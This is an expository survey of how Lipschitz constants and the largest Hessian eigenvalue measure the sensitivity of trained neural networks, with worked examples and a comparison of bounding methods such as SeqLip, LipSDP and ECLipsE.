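# Lipschitz bounds and the top Hessian eigenvalue as measures of sensitivity in trained deep networks

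## Two kinds of sensitivity: to inputs and to weights

A neural network computes an output, such as a guess at what a photograph shows, from an input and a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. The trained network can be sensitive to small changes in either the input or the weights. The Lipschitz constant measures how far the output can move when the input changes slightly. The largest eigenvalue of a matrix called the Hessian measures how much worse the network can fit its training examples when the weights change slightly.

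Researchers use both numbers to judge whether a network will withstand adversarial attacks (small input changes chosen to cause an error) and whether it will do well on new data. Published values vary enormously. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2024) computed two bounds on the Lipschitz constant of one image classifier that differ by about 40 orders of magnitude. Readers need to know exactly what such numbers measure, and in which units, to interpret them.

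### The network and its loss

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of further weights (the biases) and applies a fixed non-linear function to every entry of the result. A common choice for this function is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). With two layers the network is

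f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

and deeper networks repeat the pattern. The last layer usually has no ReLU. In a classifier its outputs are the logits, one score per class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum.

The training loss is a single number that measures how badly the network fits its training data. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class, averaged over the training examples.

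### Sensitivity to inputs

The derivative of a function of one variable measures how fast the output changes as the input changes. A network with n inputs and m outputs has n × m partial derivatives. They form the input-output Jacobian J(x), a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of output i with respect to input j. For a classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this matrix has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. A small change δ in the input changes the output by approximately J(x)δ.

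The length of Jδ depends on the direction of δ. The spectral norm of a matrix, written ‖J‖₂, is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector's Euclidean length, and it equals the matrix's largest singular value. For example, a matrix that triples the length of vectors along the first axis and leaves vectors along the second axis unchanged has spectral norm 3.

The Jacobian describes the network near one input. The Lipschitz constant covers a whole domain of inputs: it is the smallest L such that

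‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y in the domain.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, recall the classical result that the Lipschitz constant L of a differentiable function is the supremum of the Jacobian norm ‖J(x)‖₂ over the domain. L is at least as large as every Jacobian norm, because for a small enough step from x in the direction that J(x) stretches most, the ratio of output change to input change is arbitrarily close to ‖J(x)‖₂. L is also at most the supremum, because each small step along the straight line from x to y changes the output by at most the supremum times the step's length, so the total change is at most the supremum times the distance from x to y. This second argument requires the line to stay inside the domain, which is why Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*,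 state the equality for convex domains.

A ReLU network may have no derivative where the input to some ReLU is exactly zero. *LipBaB* (2021), which presents an algorithm for exact Lipschitz constants, notes that such points can be left out of the supremum. Software can still return the wrong derivative at these points. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) give the example 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x and so has slope 1 everywhere. PyTorch takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0, so it returns a slope of 2 at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis prove that for almost every ReLU network this problem does not arise.

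A function's Lipschitz constant depends on the domain. The global constant covers all possible inputs, while a local constant covers a small region, usually a ball around one input, and is never larger than the global one. Some functions have only local constants. For example, the slope of x² grows without limit, so x² has no global constant, but its constant between −1 and 1 is 2. Self-attention, the core operation of transformers, also has only local constants. A single ReLU has a global constant of 1. Its local constant is 1 near the input 1, and 0 in a ball of radius ½ around −1, where the function is flat.

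Papers differ on whether both points in the definition of a local Lipschitz constant can vary. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) fixes one of them at the centre of the region. For a ReLU and a ball of radius 2 around −1, the ratio of output change to input change is then at most ½, since the output rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 2. Jordan and Dimakis let both points vary, which restricts the ordinary definition to the region and gives a constant of 1 for the same ball.

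The exact Lipschitz constant is infeasible to compute for networks of practical size, so papers nearly always report a bound. A Lipschitz upper bound is any number proven to be at least as large as the constant. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) describes the constant as the smallest Lipschitz bound. An upper bound is a guarantee, but it may be too loose to be useful, since if 5 is an upper bound, so is 5 million. A Lipschitz lower bound is the largest Jacobian norm found at a sample of points, typically the training images, and it guarantees nothing about points outside that sample.

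### Norms and units

A Lipschitz constant has units, which depend in part on the norm used to measure the size of a change. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of squares, the maximum norm is the largest absolute entry, and the root-mean-square norm is the Euclidean norm divided by the square root of the number of entries. For example, consider a function that averages the 150,528 numbers in an ImageNet picture. In the maximum norm its constant is 1, because the average can't change by more than the largest change in any number. In the Euclidean norm its constant is 1/√150,528, or about 0.0026, because a change of length 1 moves the average most when it is spread evenly over the picture, and it then moves each number by only that much.

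Jordan and Dimakis give the general rule for functions with one output. The constant is the supremum of the gradient in what mathematicians call the dual norm. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, while the dual of the maximum norm is the sum of absolute values. (In the averaging example the gradient has 150,528 entries of 1/150,528 each, and they do sum to 1.)

Newhouse and colleagues use root-mean-square norms. A weight matrix with norm 1 in their sense has spectral norm √(d_out/d_in), where d_in and d_out are its input and output dimensions. The same conversion applies to a whole network. With 150,528 inputs and 1,000 outputs, switching from Euclidean to root-mean-square norms multiplies the Lipschitz constant by √(150,528/1,000), about 12, without any change to the network.

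The scale of the inputs matters just as much. Some programs store pixel brightness as a number from 0 to 1, and others use 0 to 255. The same classifier has a Lipschitz constant 255 times smaller on the 0–255 scale, because each unit on that scale is a smaller change in brightness. Many pipelines also normalise the pixels first. For example, Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, train on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, after subtracting the mean of 0.2860 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.3530. If a network has constant 10 on inputs normalised this way, the same network has constant 28.3 on the original 0–1 pixels and 0.11 on 0–255 pixels.

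The Lipschitz constant also depends on whether the output is taken to be the logits, the probabilities or the loss. Luo and colleagues prove that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of ½ (earlier papers had given 1), so the constant for the probabilities is at most half of that for the logits. The constant for the cross-entropy on a single example is at most √2 times that for the logits. Multiplying all logits by ten makes their constant ten times larger without changing any predicted class.

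### Sensitivity to weights

Now hold the data fixed and vary the weights. Write θ for the list of all weights and biases and ℓ(θ) for the training loss. The gradient g holds the first derivatives of ℓ, one per weight. The Hessian H holds the second derivatives, one for each pair of weights, so a network with a million weights has a Hessian with 10¹² entries. For a small change δ in the weights, Taylor's theorem gives

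ℓ(θ + δ) ≈ ℓ(θ) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

An eigenvector of the Hessian H is a direction v that H only scales, so Hv = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue. If v is a unit vector, the second derivative of the loss along v is λ. Because H is symmetric, its largest eigenvalue, λmax, is the largest second derivative of the loss along any unit vector. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) describe λmax as the worst-case local curvature.

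At a local minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero and only the curvature term remains. The largest rise in loss within a distance ρ of the minimum is then about ½ρ²λmax (*No Free Efficiency*, 2026). With λmax = 200, moving the weights by 0.01 can raise the loss by about 0.01. Trained networks often stop short of an exact minimum. The gradient term then contributes too, so λmax alone doesn't determine the largest rise.

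*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) uses "sharpness" to mean λmax. More generally, sharpness is how much the loss rises under small changes to the weights, and there are several ways to measure it. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) considers λmax, the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues), and versions of both that evaluate the loss at a finite distance instead of in the limit of tiny steps. These measures can disagree widely. For example, a loss with curvature 1,000 in one direction and zero in a million others has practically the same trace as a loss with curvature 0.001 in every direction, but its λmax is a million times larger.

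The Lipschitz constant is a property of the function a network computes, so two networks that give the same output for every input have the same constant, even if their weights differ. Computing it does not require the correct labels. λmax also depends on the function, but it depends on the parameterisation (how the weights represent the function), the loss and the data as well. For example, summing the loss over the 60,000 training images of Fashion-MNIST, instead of averaging it, multiplies λmax by 60,000.

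Newhouse and colleagues point out one link between the two sensitivities. A change to the weights of an early layer reaches the output only through the layers after it, so its effect depends on how sensitive those layers are to their inputs.

### The rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks

For any positive number α, ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z). Multiplying the weights going into a ReLU by α and dividing the weights coming out of it by α therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, apply this to a whole layer at once, replacing W₁ by αW₁ and W₂ by W₂/α. If the layer has biases, b₁ must become αb₁, while b₂ stays the same.

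The symmetry also holds for each neuron separately. Pal and Rai multiply one row of a weight matrix and the matching bias by α, and divide the matching column of the next weight matrix by α. Each hidden neuron can have its own α, so their Fashion-MNIST network, which has two hidden layers of 64 neurons, has 128 scales that can be chosen freely. They tried 20 random sets of these scales, and every output on the test images changed by less than 0.00001, which is rounding error.

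### A network with two weights

A minimal example is the network f(x) = b·ReLU(a·x), with one input, one output and positive weights a and b. Its slope is ab for positive x and 0 for negative x, so its global Lipschitz constant is ab. If a = 2 and b = 3, the global constant is 6, and the local constant is 6 near x = 1 and 0 near x = −1. Sampling only negative inputs would give a Lipschitz lower bound of 0, which is valid but uninformative.

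For λmax one needs data and a loss. Take a single training example with input x > 0 and target y, and the loss ½(f(x) − y)². Write r = abx − y for the error. Differentiating twice gives b²x² for the pair (a, a), a²x² for (b, b), and abx² + rx for the mixed pair. If the network fits the example exactly, r = 0 and the Hessian has the rows (b²x², abx²) and (abx², a²x²). Its determinant is zero, so one eigenvalue is 0 and the other equals the sum of the diagonal entries:

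λmax = (a² + b²)x².

Pal and Rai derive the same expression for many examples, with the sum of the squared inputs in place of x² and a constant for the noise in the data. For a = 2, b = 3, x = 1 and y = 6, the expression gives 13. Moving the weights by 0.01 in the steepest direction should raise the loss by ½ × 0.01² × 13 = 0.00065, and computing the loss at the new weights also gives 0.00065.

| Weights (a, b) | Training example (x, y) | Global Lipschitz constant | λmax |
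|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | (1, 6) | 6 | 13 |
| (2, 3) | (1, 5) | 6 | 13.9 |
| (2, 3) | (2, 12) | 6 | 52 |
| (2, 3) | (−1, 0) | 6 | 0 |
| (1, 6) | (1, 6) | 6 | 37 |

All five rows describe the same function, so the Lipschitz constant is 6 throughout. The first four rows also have the same weights and differ only in the training example. When the target is 5, the network no longer fits the example exactly, and the error enters the Hessian through the mixed derivative. When the input is −1, the ReLU outputs zero, and small changes to the weights have no effect. The last row is a rescaling of the first by α = ½.

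The zero eigenvalue at an exact fit comes from the same symmetry. Its eigenvector is (a, −b), the direction that raises a and lowers b by the same proportion. A small step in this direction leaves the product ab, and therefore the function, unchanged to first order.

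## How a network's Lipschitz constant is bounded from above and below

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, even for a ReLU network with two layers. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute it for every such network in polynomial time. Practical methods range from a product of layer norms, which takes seconds, to exact searches that finish only on small networks.

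### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

At almost every input, each ReLU is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0. The Jacobian of a network with K layers is then

J(x) = W_K D_{K−1} W_{K−1} ⋯ D₁ W₁,

where D_k is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each ReLU of layer k that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Apart from degenerate cases, the Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of J over all the on–off patterns that some input produces. With n hidden ReLUs there can be up to 2ⁿ patterns.

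The hardness proof uses a network with one output, second-layer weights all equal to 1, and an invertible first-layer matrix with columns h₁, …, hₙ. If σ is the vector with a 1 for each ReLU that is on and a 0 for each that is off, the Jacobian is the row (h₁·σ, …, hₙ·σ), and its squared length is the sum of the (hᵢ·σ)². Because the first-layer matrix is invertible, every pattern σ occurs at some input. Finding the Lipschitz constant therefore means maximising this convex quadratic function of σ over the corners of a cube, which is known to be NP-hard. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (Sbihi, Jan and Couellan, 2024) cites a theorem by Jordan and Dimakis that tight estimates are NP-hard too.

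Two tiny networks help compare the methods. One computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The other, an example from Sbihi and colleagues, computes x − 1 as ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x). Both have a Lipschitz constant of 1, and in both, exactly one ReLU is on at any input away from the kink. If both ReLUs could be on at once, the slope would be 0 in the first network and 2 in the second. A method that doesn't rule out this pattern can't give a bound below 2 for x − 1.

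### The product bound

The cheapest upper bound needs only the weights. Luo and colleagues give the rule behind it: when one function follows another, the Lipschitz constant of the combination is at most the product of the two constants. A linear layer has constant ‖W‖₂, whatever its bias, and a ReLU has constant 1. Hence

L ≤ ‖W_K‖₂ × ⋯ × ‖W₁‖₂.

In both tiny networks each weight matrix has spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2.

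Other activation functions contribute their own Lipschitz constants. Luo and colleagues show that the sigmoid's constant is exactly ¼, although Scaman and Virmaux list it as 1. Using 1 still gives a valid upper bound, but each sigmoid layer then multiplies the bound by an unnecessary factor of four.

Scaman and Virmaux extended the product bound to any program made of differentiable steps, in an algorithm called AutoLip. At each step in order, AutoLip multiplies the bound for every incoming quantity by the largest possible derivative with respect to that quantity, then adds the results. For the function ln(1 + e^(x/2)) + |x/2 − ω sin x| with ω positive, the first term contributes at most ½ and the second at most ½ + ω, so AutoLip returns 1 + ω, which in this case is the exact constant. On a plain feedforward network, AutoLip reduces to the product above.

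The main computation is finding the spectral norm of each weight matrix W. Power iteration estimates this norm by starting from a random vector v, repeatedly replacing v with WᵀWv scaled to length 1, and returning ‖Wv‖. Each step stretches v most along the direction that W stretches most, so v turns towards that direction.

A convolution, which slides a small set of weights across an image, is also a linear map, but its matrix W can be very large. A convolution with 3 × 3 filters, 64 input channels and 64 output channels has only 36,864 weights, but on a 56 × 56 image its matrix has about 4 × 10¹⁰ entries, nearly all of them zero. Scaman and Virmaux run power iteration without building this matrix. Each step needs the product WᵀWv, which is the gradient of ½‖f(v) − f(0)‖² with respect to v, where f is the layer and subtracting f(0) removes the bias. Any deep-learning library can compute this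 gradient.

Power iteration approaches a layer's spectral norm from below, because ‖Wv‖ never exceeds the spectral norm of W for a unit vector v. Stopping early therefore gives an estimate that is too small, and a product of such estimates may lie below the network's Lipschitz constant, so it is not a guaranteed upper bound. For example, suppose a matrix has one singular value of 1 and 999 of 0.9, and the starting vector is spread evenly over all the singular directions. After ten steps the estimate is 0.907, and over 50 such layers the product is about 130 times too small. After thirty steps the estimate for one layer is 0.9997.

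A guarantee requires an upper bound on the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, is always at least as large as the spectral norm, but often much larger. Gram iteration tightens this bound by repeatedly squaring WᵀW, taking the Frobenius norm of the result, and then taking the corresponding root. Its estimates approach the spectral norm from above.

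A second problem is numerical overflow. Single-precision numbers, the usual format in deep learning, have a maximum of about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Fifty layers, each with spectral norm 6, give a product of about 8 × 10³⁸, which the computer stores as infinity. Adding the logarithms of the norms avoids the overflow, giving 50 × log₁₀ 6 ≈ 38.9 in this example. The product bound for the 50-layer image classifier that Khromov and Singh measured exceeds the single-precision limit.

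### SeqLip

The product bound does not depend on the matrices D_k. SeqLip, also by Scaman and Virmaux, accounts for them one layer at a time. It factors each weight matrix by singular value decomposition as W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V only rotate or reflect and Σ holds the singular values. It splits the Jacobian in the middle of every inner weight matrix, with √Σ going to each side, which gives K − 1 blocks that each contain one D_k. SeqLip finds the largest norm of each block over all on–off patterns of its D_k and multiplies these maxima to get the bound.

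A two-layer network has a single block, so SeqLip tries every on/off pattern of the network's ReLUs, including patterns that no input produces. It returns the exact value, 1, for |x|. For x − 1 it returns 2 instead of 1, because it includes the impossible pattern with both ReLUs on.

Trying every pattern is feasible up to about 20 neurons per layer, or about a million patterns. For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux search by gradient ascent, a variant they call Greedy SeqLip. For very wide layers, they also keep only the 200 largest singular values. Greedy SeqLip came within 1% of the exhaustive search wherever they could run both. But it may miss the worst pattern, so its output approximates an upper bound but is not proven to be one.

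Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with 20 neurons per layer on a function of two variables to see how far the bounds are from the true Lipschitz constant. With only two inputs, a grid search over the plane comes close to that constant.

| Layers | Product of Frobenius norms | Product bound | SeqLip | Largest Jacobian norm on the data | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 648 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 4.36 | 6.56 |
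| 5 | 4,283 | 134 | 72.9 | 6.77 | 7.10 |
| 7 | 22,341 | 295 | 130 | 5.40 | 6.51 |
| 10 | 7,343,800 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 10.04 | 17.1 |

At four layers the product bound is five times too large, and at ten layers it is more than a thousand times too large. SeqLip lowers the ten-layer bound by a factor of eight, but the result is still about 140 times too large. The pattern was similar for convolutional networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. At ten layers, Greedy SeqLip lowered the product bound from 4.5 million to 820,000. On AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, it lowered the bound from 36 million to 5.5 million. A grid search over AlexNet's inputs is infeasible, so it is unknown how far 5.5 million is above the true Lipschitz constant.

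### LipSDP: one condition for all layers

SeqLip loses accuracy wherever it cuts the network. LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps all the layers together in one optimisation problem. It relies on a property called slope restriction. If the input of a ReLU changes by Δv and its output by Δz, the ratio Δz/Δv always lies between 0 and 1, and therefore

Δz² ≤ Δz Δv.

An activation function whose slope lies between α and β satisfies the general inequality (Δz − αΔv)(Δz − βΔv) ≤ 0. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) note in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* that it holds for all common activation functions.

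For a two-layer network, LipSDP multiplies the inequality of each hidden neuron by a number λⱼ ≥ 0 and adds them up. With these numbers on the diagonal of a matrix Λ, the sum reads

ΔzᵀΛΔz − ΔzᵀΛW₁Δx ≤ 0.

LipSDP then looks for a Λ and a number F > 0 that make the block matrix with rows (I, −½W₁ᵀΛ) and (−½ΛW₁, Λ − F W₂ᵀW₂) positive definite. A symmetric matrix A is positive definite if uᵀAu > 0 for every non-zero vector u. Inserting u = (Δx, Δz) gives

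‖Δx‖² + (ΔzᵀΛΔz − ΔzᵀΛW₁Δx) − F‖W₂Δz‖² > 0.

Because the bracket is at most zero and W₂Δz is the change in the output, F times the squared output change is less than the squared input change, so L ≤ 1/√F. Finding the largest possible F is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

For |x|, the condition holds for every F below 1, with Λ close to 2I, so LipSDP gives the exact constant. For x − 1, the best F is ¼ and the bound is 2, twice the true constant. The bound is loose because slope restriction constrains each ReLU separately and doesn't capture that one is off whenever the other is on.

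In deeper networks the matrix has a block for every layer and one row for every input and hidden neuron, so memory use and running time grow quickly. A variant with one λ per layer instead of one per neuron takes less computation but gives a somewhat looser bound. When Xu and Sivaranjani tested networks of 30 to 70 layers with 60 to 120 neurons per layer, standard LipSDP exceeded their one-hour limit. They had to split the networks into ten-layer pieces and multiply the bounds for the pieces, which reintroduces the weakness of the product bound at every cut.

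Another way to save memory is to rewrite LipSDP as an eigenvalue problem and solve it by gradient methods. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) describes such a reformulation, EP-LipSDP, which has the same optimum as the original. That optimum can be hard to reach in practice. Xu and Sivaranjani tested LipDiff, an eigenvalue method, and it gave the loosest bounds of any method on their small networks and did worse than the product bound on the large ones.

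### ECLipsE: the same condition, layer by layer

In 2024 Xu and Sivaranjani found that LipSDP's large matrix condition splits exactly into a chain of small ones. For a ReLU network, set M₀ = I and compute for each hidden layer

Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ Λᵢ Wᵢ Mᵢ₋₁⁻¹ Wᵢᵀ Λᵢ.

The large matrix is positive definite exactly when every Mᵢ and the matrix M_{K−1} − F W_KᵀW_K are positive definite. For given Λᵢ, the best bound on the Lipschitz constant is the square root of ‖W_K M_{K−1}⁻¹ W_Kᵀ‖₂.

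The split does not reduce accuracy. Any loss comes from choosing the Λᵢ one after another, without accounting for all the later layers. ECLipsE takes the next layer into account by solving a small semidefinite program for the Λᵢ that makes Mᵢ − c Wᵢ₊₁ᵀWᵢ₊₁ positive definite with the largest possible c. ECLipsE-Fast avoids the semidefinite program by computing sᵢ = ‖Wᵢ Mᵢ₋₁⁻¹ Wᵢᵀ‖₂ and setting Λᵢ = (2/sᵢ) I.

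The ECLipsE-Fast bound is never larger than the product bound. With this Λᵢ, every eigenvalue of Mᵢ is at least 1/sᵢ, so sᵢ₊₁ is at most ‖Wᵢ₊₁‖₂² sᵢ. Equality at every layer would give the product bound. For |x|, the product bound is 2, the ECLipsE-Fast bound is √2, and the ECLipsE bound is 1. For x − 1, all three bounds are 2.

According to Wang and colleagues, ECLipsE's bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's. Its running time grows in proportion to depth, but its memory use doesn't depend on depth, and ECLipsE-Fast's running time hardly changes with depth. They also describe newer variants that keep the closed-form approach but choose Λᵢ by other rules, often giving tighter bounds. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests, both original methods handled networks with 60 layers of 120 neurons. These were random networks with five inputs and two outputs, whereas an ImageNet classifier is trained and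 has far more of both.

### Upper bounds for a small region

The methods above cover all possible inputs, so they allow every ReLU to be on or off. In a small ball around one input, many ReLUs can't switch. A ReLU's slope is 1 if its input stays positive throughout the ball, and 0 if its input stays negative. In its simplest form, bound propagation identifies such ReLUs by computing a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer. It then bounds the Jacobian using only the on/off patterns that these limits allow.

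Knowing the range of a neuron's inputs also narrows the range of possible slopes for smooth activation functions. For example, the slope of tanh can be anything up to 1, but it stays between 0.01 and 0.07 if the input stays between 2 and 3.

ECLipsE-Gen-Local combines this idea with the layer-by-layer condition. The user supplies the weights, the centre of the ball and its radius r. At each layer the algorithm

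1. bounds the Lipschitz constant from the network's input to each neuron, by taking the square roots of the diagonal entries of Wᵢ Mᵢ₋₁⁻¹ Wᵢᵀ;
2. computes each neuron's value at the centre and allows it to move by r times that bound;
3. narrows the slope limits α and β of each neuron to what this range permits;
4. chooses Λᵢ with the narrower limits and updates Mᵢ.

Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrower slope limits never loosen the bound. If every neuron in a layer has a fixed slope on the ball, the layer is linear there, and the algorithm merges it with the next layer. If all layers are linear on the ball, the bound equals the Jacobian norm at the ball's centre.

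Xu and Sivaranjani tested local bounds on a random network with 30 layers of 128 neurons. The product bound was 3.07 × 10¹⁰, and the Jacobian norm at the centre of the input region was 0.0015. As they shrank the region's radius from 5 to 1/3,125, the local bound fell by many orders of magnitude and came close to the Jacobian norm. The most accurate version of the bound dropped sharply at a radius of 1/25.

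Only part of the gap between 10¹⁰ and 0.0015 is slack, because the first number covers every input and the second covers a single point. The largest improvements in their paper also come from comparing a local bound with a global one. At 60 layers and 120 neurons, the local bound was more than 10⁹ times smaller than the global bound from LipSDP in pieces. Part of that difference comes from a better estimator, and part from the network being flat in the region the local bound covers.

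### Exact methods

To get the right answer for x − 1, a method has to account for which on–off patterns actually occur. Mixed-integer programming does this by choosing an input x and a value σⱼ of 0 or 1 for every hidden ReLU to maximise the norm of the Jacobian. The constraint (σⱼ − ½) θⱼ(x) ≥ 0, where θⱼ(x) is the input to ReLU j, makes σⱼ equal 1 when that input is positive and 0 when it is negative. Jordan and Dimakis used this approach to compute exact local constants. Sbihi and colleagues reformulated it with quadratic constraints, which also cover the Euclidean norm, but left numerical tests to later work.

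In the x − 1 network, both ReLUs receive exactly zero at x = 1, so the constraint permits any pattern there. The solver sets both ReLUs on and returns 2. Requiring (σⱼ − ½) θⱼ(x) to be strictly positive excludes this pattern and gives 1. Since solvers can't handle strict inequalities, Sbihi and colleagues instead require the expression to be at least some small ε. The result is then a lower bound, which rises to the strict version's answer as ε shrinks. If ε is too large, real patterns are excluded. For ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1), the answer falls from 1 to 0 once ε exceeds ½. For almost all choices of weights, the strict and non-strict versions both give the exact constant.

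*LipBaB* reaches the same goal with branch and bound, which divides the input region into pieces. The algorithm computes an upper bound for each piece and keeps splitting the piece with the largest one. When each unit is either always on or always off within that piece, its bound is exact. No other piece can exceed it, so it is the Lipschitz constant over the whole region. If the user stops early, the largest remaining bound is still a valid upper bound.

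Both approaches can take exponential time in the worst case, though mixed-integer solvers are often much faster in practice. Khromov and Singh did not use the tighter estimators because the computing time would have limited their study to small datasets such as MNIST or, at most, CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs.

### Lower bounds from sampled points

Automatic differentiation and power iteration give the Jacobian norms used in a Lipschitz lower bound. Stopping the iteration early still gives a valid lower bound, because the iteration never overestimates the norm.

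Another way to bound the Lipschitz constant from below is to divide the distance between two outputs by the distance between their inputs, and take the largest ratio over all pairs. This requires a comparison for every pair, and it gave a weaker bound when Khromov and Singh tried it. For a small network late in training, the largest ratio was 8.8, while the largest Jacobian norm was 19.4.

Sampling works on any network with a Jacobian, including those for which no finite upper bound exists, but it can take a lot of computation. The ImageNet training set has about 1.2 million images, and each needs its own large Jacobian. Khromov and Singh estimate that one pass over all of them takes almost as much computation as training a 50-layer network, so they used 200,000 images. They checked the effect of using subsets on ResNet18, a smaller classifier that they also evaluated on the full set. On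 average, the maximum over a random subset was 21% below the full-set maximum for 50,000 images, 11% below for 200,000, and 6% below for 400,000. The maximum was still rising at 400,000 images, so even the full training set probably doesn't contain the natural image at which the network is steepest.

Khromov and Singh first tested how close the sampled maximum comes to the true Lipschitz constant on a problem where they could search the whole domain. They drew 45 points in the plane from three overlapping classes and trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons until it classified all of them correctly. The largest Jacobian norm at the 45 points, which is the lower bound, was 135.8. A grid of a million points over the square from −5 to 5 raised this to 144.2, and a grid over a square twice as wide found nothing higher. The lower bound was about 6% below this best estimate of the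 true constant, while the product bound, 389.1, was 2.7 times the estimate. The network was steepest along the boundaries between classes, which ran close to the training points.

A grid is impossible for ResNet18, so Khromov and Singh took the 1,000 ImageNet images with the largest Jacobian norms, averaged them in pairs, and measured the Jacobian norms at the blended images. The distribution of norms shifted upwards compared with ordinary ImageNet images, but by less than a factor of two.

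Altering CIFAR-10 images with an adversarial attack changed the lower bound by no more than 6% in either direction. This test is weaker than it may seem, because such attacks are designed to find inputs with a high loss, not inputs with a large Jacobian. Adding random noise to the inputs of another set of small networks also made little difference.

These checks suggest that the sampled maximum is a much better guide to the network's steepness near the data than the product bound, but they don't extend to all possible inputs. Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer network in the table above had a largest Jacobian norm of 10.0 on its data, and the grid search found 17.1. For their ten-layer MNIST network, the largest norm on the data was 38.3, while simulated annealing, a random search over all inputs, found 107.8. The global constant for that network is therefore at least 2.8 times the lower bound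 from the data, although the annealing may have ended up at inputs that look nothing like digits.

Random search is necessary for ReLU networks because the Jacobian is constant within each on–off pattern of the units, so the gradient of its norm is zero there and gradient ascent can't improve it. For smooth networks, Luo and colleagues use gradient methods to maximise the gradient norm directly. This also gives a lower bound, since the search may stop at a local maximum.

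Sampling can miss a steep region if the region is narrow. For example, the function x + 1,000 × [ReLU(x − ½) − ReLU(x − ½ − 10⁻⁶)] has slope 1 on the interval from 0 to 1, except on a stretch of length one millionth, where its slope is 1,001. A thousand random samples all miss that stretch 99.9% of the time, and a million all miss it 37% of the time. When they do, the lower bound is 1, and the error can't be detected from the samples. With thousands of inputs instead of one, a steep region can fill a far smaller share of the domain.

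Extreme-value methods use sampled gradient norms to estimate the maximum that sampling may miss. The best known is CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues proposed in 2018 for local constants. It draws many batches of random points from a ball around an input and records the largest gradient norm in each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard model for the maxima of quantities with an upper limit, and takes the fitted limit as the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. The estimate can be above or below the true constant, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. It also does not certify robustness, because the fit uses only the sampled gradients and cannot account for a steep region that every batch misses.

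## Why the product of layer norms overstates sensitivity

The product bound was more than a thousand times too large for the ten-layer network that Scaman and Virmaux trained. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites published overestimates ranging from a factor of 100 to more than 10²⁰.

The bound is usually exact for a single layer. Kuang and colleagues prove that, for almost every square weight matrix and bias vector, some input puts all the neurons at their steepest slope at once. At that input, the layer can stretch a change by the full spectral norm of its weight matrix. The overestimate arises when another weight matrix follows the activation functions.

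### Layers that stretch different directions

A matrix's spectral norm measures the size of its largest stretch but not the direction. Suppose W₁ multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, while W₂ multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. Each matrix has spectral norm 10, so the product bound is 100. But W₂W₁ is the identity matrix, which has norm 1. With ReLUs between the two layers, the network computes (ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂)), and its Lipschitz constant is also 1. Replacing both 0.1 entries with 0 makes the output zero for every input, but the product bound is still 100.

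Kuang and colleagues show how uneven stretching produces this gap. In a chain of square linear layers that has no activation functions and computes the identity, the layers other than W_K must together undo W_K, so the product of their norms is at least ‖W_K⁻¹‖₂. The product bound for the whole chain is therefore at least ‖W_K‖₂‖W_K⁻¹‖₂. This is the condition number of W_K, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. The same holds for every other layer, so the bound equals the true constant of 1 only if each layer stretches all directions equally.

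In a ReLU network, each ReLU either keeps one coordinate or sets it to zero. Scaman and Virmaux point out that the product bound is exact only if, at every activation layer, this is enough to turn u, the output direction of one matrix's largest stretch, into v, the input direction that the next matrix stretches most. They calculate the largest overlap the ReLUs can produce when u and v are independent random unit vectors with many entries. The overlap is the sum of uᵢvᵢ over the ReLUs that are on, so it is largest when exactly those with positive uᵢvᵢ are on. With n neurons, |uᵢvᵢ| averages 2/(πn), and about half of the products are positive, so the largest overlap is close to n × ½ × 2/(πn) = 1/π.

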